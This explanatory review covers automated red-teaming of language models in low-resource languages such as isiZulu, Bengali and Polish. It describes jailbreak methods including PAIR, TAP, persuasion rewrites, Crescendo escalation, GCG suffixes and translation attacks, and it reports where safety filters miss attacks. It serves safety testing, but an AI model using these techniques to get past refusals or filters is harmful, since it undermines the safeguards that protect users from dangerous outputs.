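# How Well Attacker Models Write Adversarial Prompts in Low-Resource Languages

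## What automated red-teaming is and which languages count as low-resource

Automated red-teaming tests the safety of a large language model by having a second language model attack it. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A prompt that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak, and red-teaming is the deliberate search for such prompts. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a controlled exercise that developers typically run on their own models to fix the weaknesses they find. People can do this by hand, but it takes inventiveness and a lot of time, so researchers now use a model for much of the work.

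Most of this testing happens in English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 papers, finds the same bias toward English in safety benchmarks, red-teaming and the filters that companies place around their models. Yet people also use these models in isiZulu, Bengali and Kiswahili. A tester who wants to cover those languages needs adversarial prompts in them, and the attacker model may write those prompts badly. How much that matters depends on how the test works.

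### The loop of attacker, target and judge

An automated test has an attacker model, which writes the adversarial prompts, a target model, which receives them, and a judge, which decides whether the target's answer was harmful. The judge can be a model or a person. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, gave the arrangement a simple form that later work has built on. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), runs like this:

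1. The tester gives the attacker model a harmful goal, along with instructions on how to pursue it, and the attacker writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target model answers the prompt.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and scores the pair as a success or a failure.
4. After a failure, the prompt, the answer and the score go back to the attacker, which writes a new prompt.

The attacker is given the whole history of its failed attempts, while the target receives each prompt without the earlier ones. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations for each goal, with at most three rounds in each, so the attacker had up to 90 tries per goal. PAIR requires only the ability to send text to the target and read its replies.

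Studies usually measure the outcome by attack success rate (ASR), classically the number of adversarial queries that the judge marks as successful divided by the number of queries in the test set. But they differ in what they count as one query, which can change the ASR greatly. Suppose an attacker's attempts are independent and its ASR per attempt is 5%. If it has ten attempts at each goal and needs only one success, its ASR per goal is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Chao and colleagues count per goal, and report that PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 goals against Vicuna, an open chat model, 48 against the GPT-4 of the time, and none against Claude 2.

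Studies also use different judges. Some only look for stock refusal phrases. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 100 prompts and answers that three experts had labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority 88% of the time. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, agreed 76% of the time. It missed 47% of the real jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless answers. The team chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks, so the PAIR figures are probably too low.

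The choice of attacker also affects the ASR, so a low score can come from a poor attacker as well as from a safe target. Given the same goals and the same target (Vicuna), the open model Mixtral succeeded 88% of the time, Vicuna itself 78% and GPT-3.5, the largest of the three, 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered and that it was worse at following the required output format.

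### Four methods that depend on prose

PAIR's instructions steer the attacker towards role-play, logical appeal or an appeal to authority. Role-play worked best, accounting for 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks against Vicuna. All three are ordinary writing techniques, in which the attacker has to set a scene or make a case that the target will go along with.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). The attacker writes several variations of a prompt at each step, and an evaluator model removes the unpromising ones before the target sees them. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of harmful requests, compared with 60% for the best earlier method, and it sent the target fewer queries. Most of the gain came from writing more variations. When the attacker wrote only one per step, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from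 84% to 48%.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including expert endorsement, storytelling and appeals to shared values, and trained a model to rewrite a blunt harmful request using any one of them. Within ten trials, the method reached an ASR above 92% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An answer counted as a success only if the judge gave it the top harm score of 5 out of 5.

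Crescendo, introduced by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, spreads an attack over a conversation. It begins with an innocent question on a related topic and escalates in small steps, each referring back to something the target has just written, so no single message need look harmful. The researchers also built an automated version in which a language model writes the questions and adjusts them after a refusal. In another language, this model has to read the target's replies as well as write the questions.

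Gradient-based attacks do not depend on the attacker's fluency, because nobody has to compose a sentence. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and attaches a string of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. An algorithm searches for the string that makes the model most likely to open its reply by agreeing. It uses the gradient, which is calculated from the model's internal workings, to choose which token replacements to try. The resulting string is usually gibberish.

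The price is access and conspicuousness. The search requires a model whose internals are open, although Zou and colleagues found that strings from open models often worked on closed ones too. It also took about 256,000 queries per goal in the comparison that Chao and colleagues ran, against 10 per success for PAIR on the same target. And gibberish is easy to catch. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable, cut GCG's success against Vicuna from 56% to 3%, while PAIR only fell from 88% to 81%. (Against GPT-3.5 the filter hurt PAIR much more, taking it from 51% to 17%.)

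PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo all work through meaning and tone, so a scene, argument or piece of flattery has no effect unless it is intelligible to the target model. All four teams worked with goals in English, which their attacker models write fluently, so there was little reason to doubt the quality of the prose. That quality is in doubt when the attacker model has little command of the language.

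### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. A common cut-off is based on a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies a large part of the training text for most language models. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%.

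*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) applies the same rule to four languages of southern and eastern Africa. Afrikaans and Kiswahili (Swahili) each have a 0.0095% share, isiZulu has 0.0011% and isiXhosa has 0.0007%. Afrikaans and Kiswahili would need about ten times their present share to reach the rule's threshold, and isiXhosa would need more than 140 times.

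The rule is based on how much web text a language has, not how many people speak it. South Africa alone has 14.6 million speakers of isiZulu, 9.8 million of isiXhosa and 6.4 million of Afrikaans, according to *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026), which presents a text collection and a language model for the country's languages. So isiZulu has more than twice as many speakers there as Afrikaans, but less than an eighth of Afrikaans's share of the archive. A person who speaks isiZulu at home but writes online in English adds nothing to the isiZulu total. Deng and colleagues class Bengali, the extreme case, as low-resource even though they put its native speakers at 285 million. These languages are not marginal for testing either. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of adversarial prompts in English and seven African languages, includes only African languages with more than 10 million speakers, among them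 Kiswahili and isiXhosa.

Another scheme sorts languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data exists for them, from the "Left-Behinds", with virtually none, to the "Winners". Under this scheme, Bengali moves up to the middle group, and Arabic and Hindi, which are medium-resource by their share of Common Crawl, count as high-resource. Two papers' averages for "low-resource languages" may therefore cover quite different languages. Under either scheme, few safety datasets cover the languages with the least data. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that 89.7% of the safety datasets in their review included at least one language from the top class of the six-class scheme, and 7.7% included one from the lowest.

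Data share is also only a rough guide to how well a model will write in a language. Afrikaans and Kiswahili have the same share but may not be equally hard. Afrikaans is a West Germanic language, like English. Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa are Bantu languages, which pack several units of meaning into one word and sort nouns into many classes, and a model has far less related text to learn these patterns from.

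### When translation alone was enough

In 2023 the attacker did not have to write well, or at all. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took 520 harmful English requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and put them through Google Translate into twelve languages. They sent the results to GPT-4, translated its answers back into English, and had people label each answer as harmful, as a refusal or as unclear. They added no persuasion and no role-play. Some of their results, with one attempt per request:

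| Language of the request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's best-known figure is 79%, the share of requests for which at least one of the four low-resource languages (the first four in the table) produced a harmful answer. This gives the attacker four tries per request, but the mid-resource and high-resource groups also had four languages each and reached only 22% and 11%. isiZulu alone came close to the 56% success rate of AIM, a popular role-play jailbreak in English. Yong and colleagues attribute the result to mismatched generalisation, meaning that GPT-4 had learnt enough isiZulu to answer, but its safety training, mostly in English, had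 not carried over. A low success rate does not always mean that GPT-4 refused. In Hmong it seldom did, but it often misunderstood the request, which the table counts as unclear.

Deng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more careful translations. Their dataset, MultiJail, has 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages, three from each resource level. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Kiswahili and Javanese. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers from English translations. Counting each prompt once per language, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the English prompts, 4.3% of those in high-resource languages and 14.9% of those in low-resource languages. GPT-4's figures were 1.0%, 3.6% and 10.2%.

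These rates are much lower than those Yong and colleagues reported, but the prompts, languages and judges all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Bengali, at 28.3%, accounts for much of ChatGPT's low-resource average. Kiswahili's rate was 7.9%, no higher than that of Vietnamese, a high-resource language.

Deng and colleagues then put the AIM jailbreak, in English, before the translated prompts. ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to an average of 80.9% across the nine languages, and to 83.5% for Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski compare their own plain translations with this 83.5%, not with the 7.9% for Kiswahili without the jailbreak, which makes the decline since 2023 look far steeper.

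In two smaller experiments in the same paper, machine translation weakened the long, elaborate AIM prompt but not bare requests. When Deng and colleagues replaced native speakers' translations of the bare requests with Google's, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate hardly changed, going from 10.2% to 11.2%. When they also used Google Translate on the AIM text, which had been in English, the rate fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, and it fell most in the low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT did not fully understand the instructions in those languages. The translation may also have made the text worse, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

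*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that safety is still uneven across languages. But by 2026 translation alone had mostly stopped working for single prompts, so the quality of the writing matters more than it used to. The prompt has to be persuasive in isiZulu or Bengali, as it would in English, and the tester needs a person or model who can write it well in that language.

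## What goes wrong when a model writes attacks in a language it barely commands

The simplest way to get an adversarial prompt in isiZulu is to ask the attacker model to write one. This is direct generation, in which the attacker writes in the target language without a translation system, so the prompt can only be as good as the attacker's isiZulu.

Most measurements of what goes wrong come from studies of ordinary writing, such as encyclopedia entries, essays and chat replies. These studies measure how often models make a certain mistake, but we can only infer how that mistake would affect an attack. The main exception is a study of Polish that tested thousands of model-written adversarial prompts on ten targets.

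### Drifting into another language

The most basic fault is writing in the wrong language. A model may answer entirely in the wrong language, switch for a line, or insert a stray word. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, call this language confusion and built a benchmark of 7,100 prompts in 15 languages to measure it. Their main metric, the line-level pass rate, is the share of responses in which every line is in the language the user wanted.

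The benchmark covers two situations. In one, the user writes in the language they want back. In the other, the user gives instructions in English and asks for the answer in a different language, as when an attacker model is given an English brief. Such briefs also tend to be complicated, since they have to set out a goal, a strategy and an output format. The benchmark's complex English prompts, with a median length of 159 words, are its closest match to these briefs.

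| Model | Prompt in the wanted language | English prompts, all sets | English prompts, complex set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3% | 95.4% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% | 67.7% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |

Command R, a model from the researchers' own company, Cohere, almost never failed when prompted in the wanted language, but it failed on 61% of the complex English prompts. Prompt length does not seem to be the cause, because the team found no clear pattern when they grouped prompts by length. The position of the language instruction did matter. Command R passed about 85% of the time when the instruction stood alone at the start or end of the prompt, and 69% when it was part of the task description. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better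 on the same 15 languages. None of those languages is low-resource, so the table doesn't show how often a model would switch from isiXhosa to another language.

A model chooses each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. In 15 Chinese responses from Command R, Marchisio and colleagues found nine points where the model switched to English. The average entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates, was 1.23 at those points and 0.36 elsewhere. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice more random, therefore lets in more stray words. Among responses with no line in the wrong language, the share that were also free of stray English words fell from 97.2% at temperature 0 to 86.5% at temperature 1. This is a problem for testers who want a high temperature to get more varied prompts.

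A low temperature does not stop the model from switching languages either. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points at which Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching and found that a token in the wrong language ranked first 56.74% of the time. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time, so when the wrong language ranked first, a usable token was almost always second or third.

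The attacker model usually drifts towards English, as *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) also reports for Llama3-8B. This can weaken an attack, because the target's safety training tends to be strongest in English. It also distorts the measurement, because unless someone checks the prompts, the ASR for isiZulu will include attempts that were partly or wholly in English.

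Some English in a prompt might help, though, since many people mix it into their speech and a target may understand the mixture better. *TukaBench* tested prompts that deliberately mixed English with African languages. Compared with prompts in the African language alone, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were off-target fell by 8.0 percentage points, to 12.7%. ASR (the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer) also fell, by 2.0 points to 23.9%. So GPT-4o understood more of the prompts without giving more harmful answers. Native speakers had also corrected these mixtures to make them sound natural, which doesn't happen when a model slips into English by accident.

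### Errors in grammar and word choice

An attacker model that stays in the right language may still write it badly. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) had commercial models write simple sentences of 5 to 15 words in ten African languages, including Hausa, Wolof and Chichewa. Native-speaker linguists rated each sentence's naturalness from 1 to 7, and the team picked the best model for each language. Eight of the ten languages scored above 5.

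A sentence rated 5 is understandable but clearly unnatural. The team's English illustration of a 5 is "Many foods from community can help us health-wise," and its illustration of a 7 is "Many foods in our community can help our health." The rated sentences were also short and on everyday themes, whereas a role-play scene can run to several paragraphs, which gives the model many more chances to make mistakes.

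Open models have done worse. *MAKIEval* (2025), a test of cultural awareness, first included Hausa and Yoruba but dropped both because the open models' output was often ungrammatical or unrelated to the prompt.

*Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) breaks errors down by type. Tulu is a language of south-western India with very little digital text. The researchers added grammar notes and a list of forms to avoid to the prompt, which raised the raters' average score from 2.0 to 4.0 out of 5. In a sample of 200 responses, more than half of the errors were grammatical. Word forms built by applying a rule too widely made up 22% of all errors, verb agreement 18% and case markers 15%.

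Some of these mistakes could change what a prompt means. In a language with case endings, a wrong ending can swap the subject and object, and the target model may then answer a different question. A wrong noun can make the request so vague that the answer is harmless. Other mistakes leave the meaning intact and only make the speaker sound less credible. People would probably find a supposed expert less convincing if he got verb endings wrong, but none of these studies looked at whether target models react the same way.

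The attacker is also unlikely to catch its own errors. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that models that translate well into high-resource languages are close to chance at judging whether sentences in those languages are grammatical. They tend to accept ungrammatical sentences more often than they reject grammatical ones, so ungrammatical prompts could easily get past the evaluator model in TAP. However, many of the benchmark's errors are ones that native speakers often make, so a target may well understand prompts that contain them.

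A good reading comprehension score in a language is weak evidence that a model can write an attack in it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers seven tasks in 14 African languages, and translation is the hardest of them for models. The report attributes this to the fact that translation requires models to produce the language as well as understand it.

### English-shaped phrasing

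A sentence can be grammatical and still follow English habits. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) asked six open models to describe 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, Chinese and French, and compared the descriptions with the articles people wrote in each language.

They compared vocabulary using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD(P‖Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M). P and Q are the word frequencies of the human and model text, M is their average, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is zero when the frequencies are identical. For syntax, they turned every sentence into a tree of grammatical relations, counted the structures that pairs of trees share, and calculated how far the model's mix of structures was from the human mix. The small difference between two sets of human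 text serves as a baseline.

In English, the best model's vocabulary divergence was 23.3%, close to the human baseline of 23.1%. In Chinese, the best model was Llama 3.1, at 33.3% against a baseline of 25.9%. Its syntactic divergence in Chinese was 10.3%, against 2.9% for human text. The models' syntax also differed from human syntax in English, so this gap alone doesn't prove an English influence. But Guo and colleagues also compared across languages, and found that the structures in Llama 3.1's Chinese were closer to human English than to human Chinese. For example, a pattern of pronoun, auxiliary and verb, as in "it was built", occurred 175 times in 40,000 three-word sequences of native English, 10 times in native Chinese and 56 times in Llama 3.1's Chinese.

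All the models wrote more natural Chinese when the prompt was in Chinese than when it was in English, but the results for French were mixed. Prompting in English may therefore make both the drift and the accent worse. Temperature is harder to set, because raising it made every model's vocabulary more natural but also made Command R produce more stray English words.

English-influenced phrasing is probably a mild handicap for a single attack. Chinese written this way is still intelligible, and when Guo and colleagues tried to collect human ratings, annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from individual texts. The pattern only becomes clear across many texts, so it is more of a problem for a test set, where thousands of prompts with the same borrowed constructions are a poor sample of how people write. A target model trained mostly on English may even understand English-influenced isiZulu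 more easily than idiomatic isiZulu. Nobody has measured this influence in isiZulu with this method, which needs a large body of native text and a reliable grammatical parser, and most low-resource languages have neither.

### The wrong register

Errors in register, the level of formality, including the form of address, were the most common type in Tulu, at 25%. Strong commercial models also make them. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), native speakers rated 72 responses in three Indian languages, all written in Latin letters, as is common in chats. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.73 out of 12 points and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.30, mainly because GPT-5.5 did better on naturalness and register. The raters called Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses too formal for the conversational prompts in all three languages.

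Poor command of a language can weaken an attack that relies on tone more than it weakens a bare request. If the attacker sets up a conversation between old friends and then uses the formal pronoun, the scene is no longer convincing. The same stiffness would do no harm in a prompt that imitates an official letter or quotes an expert. A stiff attacker might therefore do relatively well with appeals to authority and badly with role-play, which was the most successful strategy in PAIR's English tests.

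A tester who doesn't speak the language will find these problems hard to spot, and another model can't be relied on to catch them. In *The Invisible Gap*, a language model's scores differed from native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12 on average. It gave one response 10.4, while the native reader gave it 3. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) compares a model's fluency ratings with people's in six languages. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.69 for Acehnese and 0.15 for Hitu, both languages of Indonesia. *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (2025) reports abandoning model judges after measuring a correlation of about 0.54 for the Lanna dialect.

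### Repetitive prompts and misread replies

A model that can phrase a request in only a few ways will tend to write similar prompts. Extra attempts raise the ASR per goal only if they differ. Ten near copies of a prompt will mostly succeed or fail together, so they help little more than one attempt. TAP, which depends on varied prompts, would lose much of its advantage.

Researchers usually measure repetition by the overlap in wording between prompts. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) subtracts this overlap from 1 and reports a diversity of about 0.84 for attack prompts in English. Because the score is based on wording, random misspellings would also raise it. Giving the model more words to use can also cause problems. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* reports that a model given vocabulary compiled by people wrote some sentences that were correct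 but sounded unnatural to native speakers, who did not know all the words.

The attacker also has to read the target's replies, which may be in Chichewa even if its brief is in English. *TukaBench* includes harmless prompts, which show how often models give off-target answers when they have no reason to refuse. DeepSeek 3.2 did so on 11% of these prompts in English and 44% in Chichewa. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 12% in English and 24% in Yorùbá. These models were acting as targets, but a model that misreads a simple question will probably misread a reply too.

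In a loop like PAIR's, an attacker that misreads the target's reply will revise its prompt badly. If the target answers off-topic because it did not understand the prompt, and the attacker takes this for a refusal, the attacker will disguise the request further when it should make it plainer. PAIR's attacker also receives the judge's score, which shows that the attempt failed but not why. Crescendo is more vulnerable to misreadings because each of its messages builds on the target's last reply.

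### When mistakes get past a filter

Bad spelling can make a safety filter less accurate. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) added typos, scanning errors and missing diacritics (the marks on letters such as ą and ś) to 900 Polish texts, most of them model answers. The changes affected about 8% of the characters on average and left the meaning largely intact. They scored each filter by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed harmful texts and false alarms. Llama Guard 3 fell from 0.84 to 0.75, and GPT-4.1, used as a filter, fell from 0.81 to 0.56. A small classifier that the team had trained on Polish fell only from 0.93 to 0.91.

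An attacker that leaves out diacritics might get the same benefit by accident. The comparison is limited because the team added these errors artificially, and a lower F1 can also mean that the filter blocks more harmless text. Wrong case endings and odd word choices may affect a filter quite differently from typos. A perplexity filter would be more likely to stop a clumsy prompt than a fluent one.

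*TukaBench* also includes an attack that deliberately adds random characters to the prompt, and it raised the attack success rate (ASR). But that attack keeps adjusting the noise until the target complies, while an attacker model with poor Yorùbá makes mistakes that aren't tuned to the target.

### The Polish version of Rainbow Teaming

Krasnodębska, Chrabąszcz and Kusa (2025), in *Rainbow-Teaming for the Polish Language*, tried direct generation on a large scale. They adapted *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), a method that searches for adversarial prompts across a grid of risk categories and attack styles. In the original, the attacker model keeps rewriting existing prompts, and a judge compares the target's answers to decide which prompt to keep. The Polish team kept the categories and styles but left out the search, so every prompt came from a single pass:

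1. A program randomly picked one of 14 risk categories and one of 10 styles, such as role-play, slang or emotional manipulation. It then picked a specific activity and a specific version of the style from lists of 278 and 124, which language models had drafted and people had reviewed.
2. Bielik-11B-v2.2, an open model made for Polish, turned the combination into a question in Polish of at most two sentences.
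3. Llama Guard 3 classified the question, and the team kept it only if the classifier called it unsafe.

Of about 20,000 prompts, 18,656 remained. The team also made 9,724 harmless prompts on the same topics to measure how often the targets refused without good reason.

They had also tried using Mixtral models to write the attacks, but discarded the results because the models had too limited a command of Polish and could not handle its dialects or wordplay. Mixtral had been the best of the three attackers in Chao and colleagues' English comparison.

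Bielik's prompts were usually well formed but often missed the requested style. One reviewer read 473 of the harmful prompts and found 90% correctly generated, meaning they had the right format, made logical sense and did not include an answer. Only 43.4% had the requested style, compared with 71.7% of the harmless prompts, which a different reviewer checked. Deliberate misspellings and uncommon dialects worked least often. The team notes that some combinations of style and topic make little sense, such as a historical scenario for a computer crime, and that the two reviewers may have judged differently. Nobody rated the prompts for naturalness or register, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of their fluency.

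The ASR here is the share of the harmful prompts for which Llama Guard classified the target's answer as unsafe, with no follow-up messages:

| Target | ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 7B | 63.8% | 0.5% |
| Bielik 11B (also the attacker) | 45.3% | 0.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 21.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 0.9% |
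| PLLuM Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| PLLuM Mistral 12B | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| PLLuM Llama 8B | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| PLLuM Llama 70B | 0.6% | 6.5% |

An 11-billion-parameter model with good Polish got harmful answers from much larger targets, using two-sentence prompts without any revision. Mixtral's Polish was too poor for writing the attacks, but it understood them well enough to give harmful answers to 31.9% of them.

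The very low figures are for PLLuM, a family of models that its developers had adapted to Polish and trained on Polish adversarial prompts. Their report, *PLLuM* (2025), uses the same 18,656 prompts and warns of evaluation leakage, where a model does well because its training resembled the test. The developers then built a new set of prompts independently in English and Polish, with slang, dialect and typos.

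Llama Guard is a weak point in the design, since it both filtered the prompts and judged the answers. Polish is not among the eight languages it officially supports, and the risk categories it assigned often differed from those the human reviewers chose. The filter also removed any harmful prompt that Llama Guard did not flag, including those whose odd wording had hidden the harm, so the study can't show whether faulty Polish helps a prompt past a filter. The Bielik scores may also be somewhat high, because Bielik sometimes attached a warning to a harmful answer and Llama Guard still counted the answer as unsafe.

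*PL-Guard* describes Polish as a medium-resource language. Polish has several language models of its own, so the researchers could replace Mixtral with Bielik when Mixtral's Polish fell short. A tester working in Hitu or Dholuo may have no such replacement.

### Willing attackers and the languages they know

The choice of Bielik illustrates a difficulty in selecting an attacker model. The model must comply with requests for harmful prompts and be able to write them in the target language, and these two abilities are often found in different models. Commercial models wrote the fairly natural sentences in African languages that DeRenzi and colleagues collected, but their developers have trained them to refuse harmful requests. Chao and colleagues suspected that such training made GPT-3.5 a worse attacker even in English. Open models often refuse less, but those in *MAKIEval* could not write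 usable Hausa or Yoruba. These studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough.

In English, a tester can avoid the problem by using a small attacker model. Dang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write the prompts for RainbowPlus, their extension of Rainbow Teaming. Against Ministral 8B, with one set of starting prompts, 95.6% of the attacks succeeded when they kept the best prompt in each cell of the grid, compared with 54.4% for the original method. A small model has plenty of English to work with, but its command of a language that makes up a thousandth of a percent of the web is likely to be far worse, and the tester may not notice. In *The Invisible Gap*, automatic scores differed most from native speakers' ratings for an open model, Qwen3.5-35B.

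Models built for particular languages partly solve this problem. Bielik wrote Polish fluently enough and complied with requests for attacks. Its own ASR of 45% suggests that it complied because its safety training was weak. *TukaBench* made a similar compromise for Yorùbá. Its human-written English prompts only needed translating, but commercial language models often refused to translate harmful text. Google Translate did not refuse, but it was unreliable with Yorùbá diacritics. *TukaBench* therefore used AfriqueQwen-8B, an open model with extra training in African languages, and paid native speakers to correct its translations.

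## Writing the attack in English and translating it

A tester who can't find an attacker model that is both willing and fluent in the target language can have the attacker write in English and use a separate system to translate the prompt. This is the common fallback because one English attacker can serve every language the translator covers. The quality of the prompts then depends on the translator's command of the target language instead of the attacker's.

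In a single-prompt test, the translator only has to translate the attacker's English prompt before the target answers. In a conversation, the translator also has to translate the target's replies into English so that the attacker can respond to them.

### How MM-ART works

A team at Amazon built a pipeline of this kind for whole conversations. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, call their method MM-ART. Each conversation has five turns, and a turn is one prompt and one reply:

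1. A language model writes an opening prompt, or conversation starter, in English. It works from five human-written examples in one of seven safety categories, such as misinformation or privacy.
2. Amazon Translate, a commercial service, translates the starter, and the target model receives only the translation.
3. The target replies in the test language, and Amazon Translate puts the reply into English.
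4. The attacker model, Mixtral 8x7B, reads the English version of the conversation and writes the next prompt in English, keeping to the same topic.
5. Amazon Translate translates the new prompt, and the target receives it along with the earlier turns in the test language. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the fifth reply.

The method therefore produces parallel transcripts in English and Hindi. The attacker works from the English transcript and the target from the Hindi one. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also uses the English transcript, so it does not need to process Hindi.

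Singhania and colleagues had Mixtral write in English because they saw the quality of generated text drop when they prompted models in other languages, though they report no measurements of this drop. They also didn't test Mixtral writing directly in Hindi or Japanese, so their results can't show how much writing in English and then translating helped.

Writing in English and translating widened the choice of attacker. Llama and Claude models refused to write adversarial prompts, so the team used Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which have less safety training. Mixtral, which had been useless as an attacker in Polish, wrote English starters about as effective as those of experienced human testers. Averaged over all targets and languages, 61.9% of conversations begun with Mixtral's starters led to an unsafe reply, compared with 60.8% for the testers' starters. The rate for Mistral 7B, which worked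 from simpler instructions, was 50.8%.

### Results in seven languages

The targets were four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, Mistral Large 2 and Command R+. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of conversations in which the judge found an unsafe reply at or before a given turn.

| Language | ASR after 1 turn | ASR after 5 turns | Range across targets after 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
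| English | 23.6% | 40.9% | 27.0–58.8% |
| Spanish | 22.8% | 44.7% | 29.3–64.5% |
| French | 24.4% | 48.5% | 31.4–68.3% |
| German | 27.7% | 53.0% | 34.6–80.1% |
| Arabic | 34.3% | 59.0% | 45.1–74.6% |
| Hindi | 38.3% | 65.8% | 51.5–87.6% |
| Japanese | 42.2% | 71.1% | 58.2–94.2% |

After five turns, the average rate was 40.9% in English, 48.7% in the other three languages with Latin alphabets and 68.5% in the non-Latin group. The non-Latin average covers only Hindi and Japanese, and including Arabic lowers it to 65.3%. The rates also depend on the judge, since Llama Guard 3 gave rates four to five times lower.

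The translated conversations succeeded more often than the English originals, even though translation may have weakened them. The attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, the safest target in English, rose from 27.0% in English to 65.4% in Japanese. The team suspects that safety training consists mostly of short English conversations, which would leave models' defences weaker in other languages and in later turns. If so, an attack can lose some of its force in translation and still succeed more often than it does in English, because the target's defences are weaker too.

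None of the seven languages is low-resource by the 0.1% rule, and commercial translators have plenty of training text for all of them. The results show that the pipeline works when the translation is good, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in isiXhosa.

### Comparing human and machine translation

The design relies on Deng and colleagues' earlier finding that bare requests drew about as many unsafe answers from ChatGPT when translated by Google as when translated by native speakers. Singhania and colleagues ran their own check on 178 of the MultiJail prompts, in Italian, Arabic, Thai and Bengali. The human translations were a good standard for comparison because a second group of native speakers had checked a sample of them, aiming for a pass rate above 97%.

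For Italian, Arabic and Thai, human and machine translations performed similarly, with machine translation often having a slightly higher ASR. For Bengali, machine translation noticeably lowered the ASR, though by less than 5 percentage points. The team suggests that the machine translation missed some subtleties of the language. They compared only the first turn because MM-ART translates every later prompt by machine.

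The comparison supports using machine translation for short requests in well-covered languages. It doesn't show whether this holds for languages with fewer resources, because the only low-resource language tested was Bengali, which is among the best resourced of that group. The size of the Bengali loss is also uncertain, since 5 points on 178 prompts is only about nine prompts per target.

It also doesn't settle the matter for longer persuasion. Most MultiJail prompts are the opening lines of conversations from an older red-teaming collection, and Singhania and colleagues describe them as direct questions, so a translator only has to keep the request recognisable. The long AIM role-play became less effective when Deng and colleagues machine-translated it, while the bare requests did not. Marx and Dunaiski found that the success of multi-turn attacks in four African languages closely tracked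 the quality of the machine translation.

### Lost tone, idiom and wordplay

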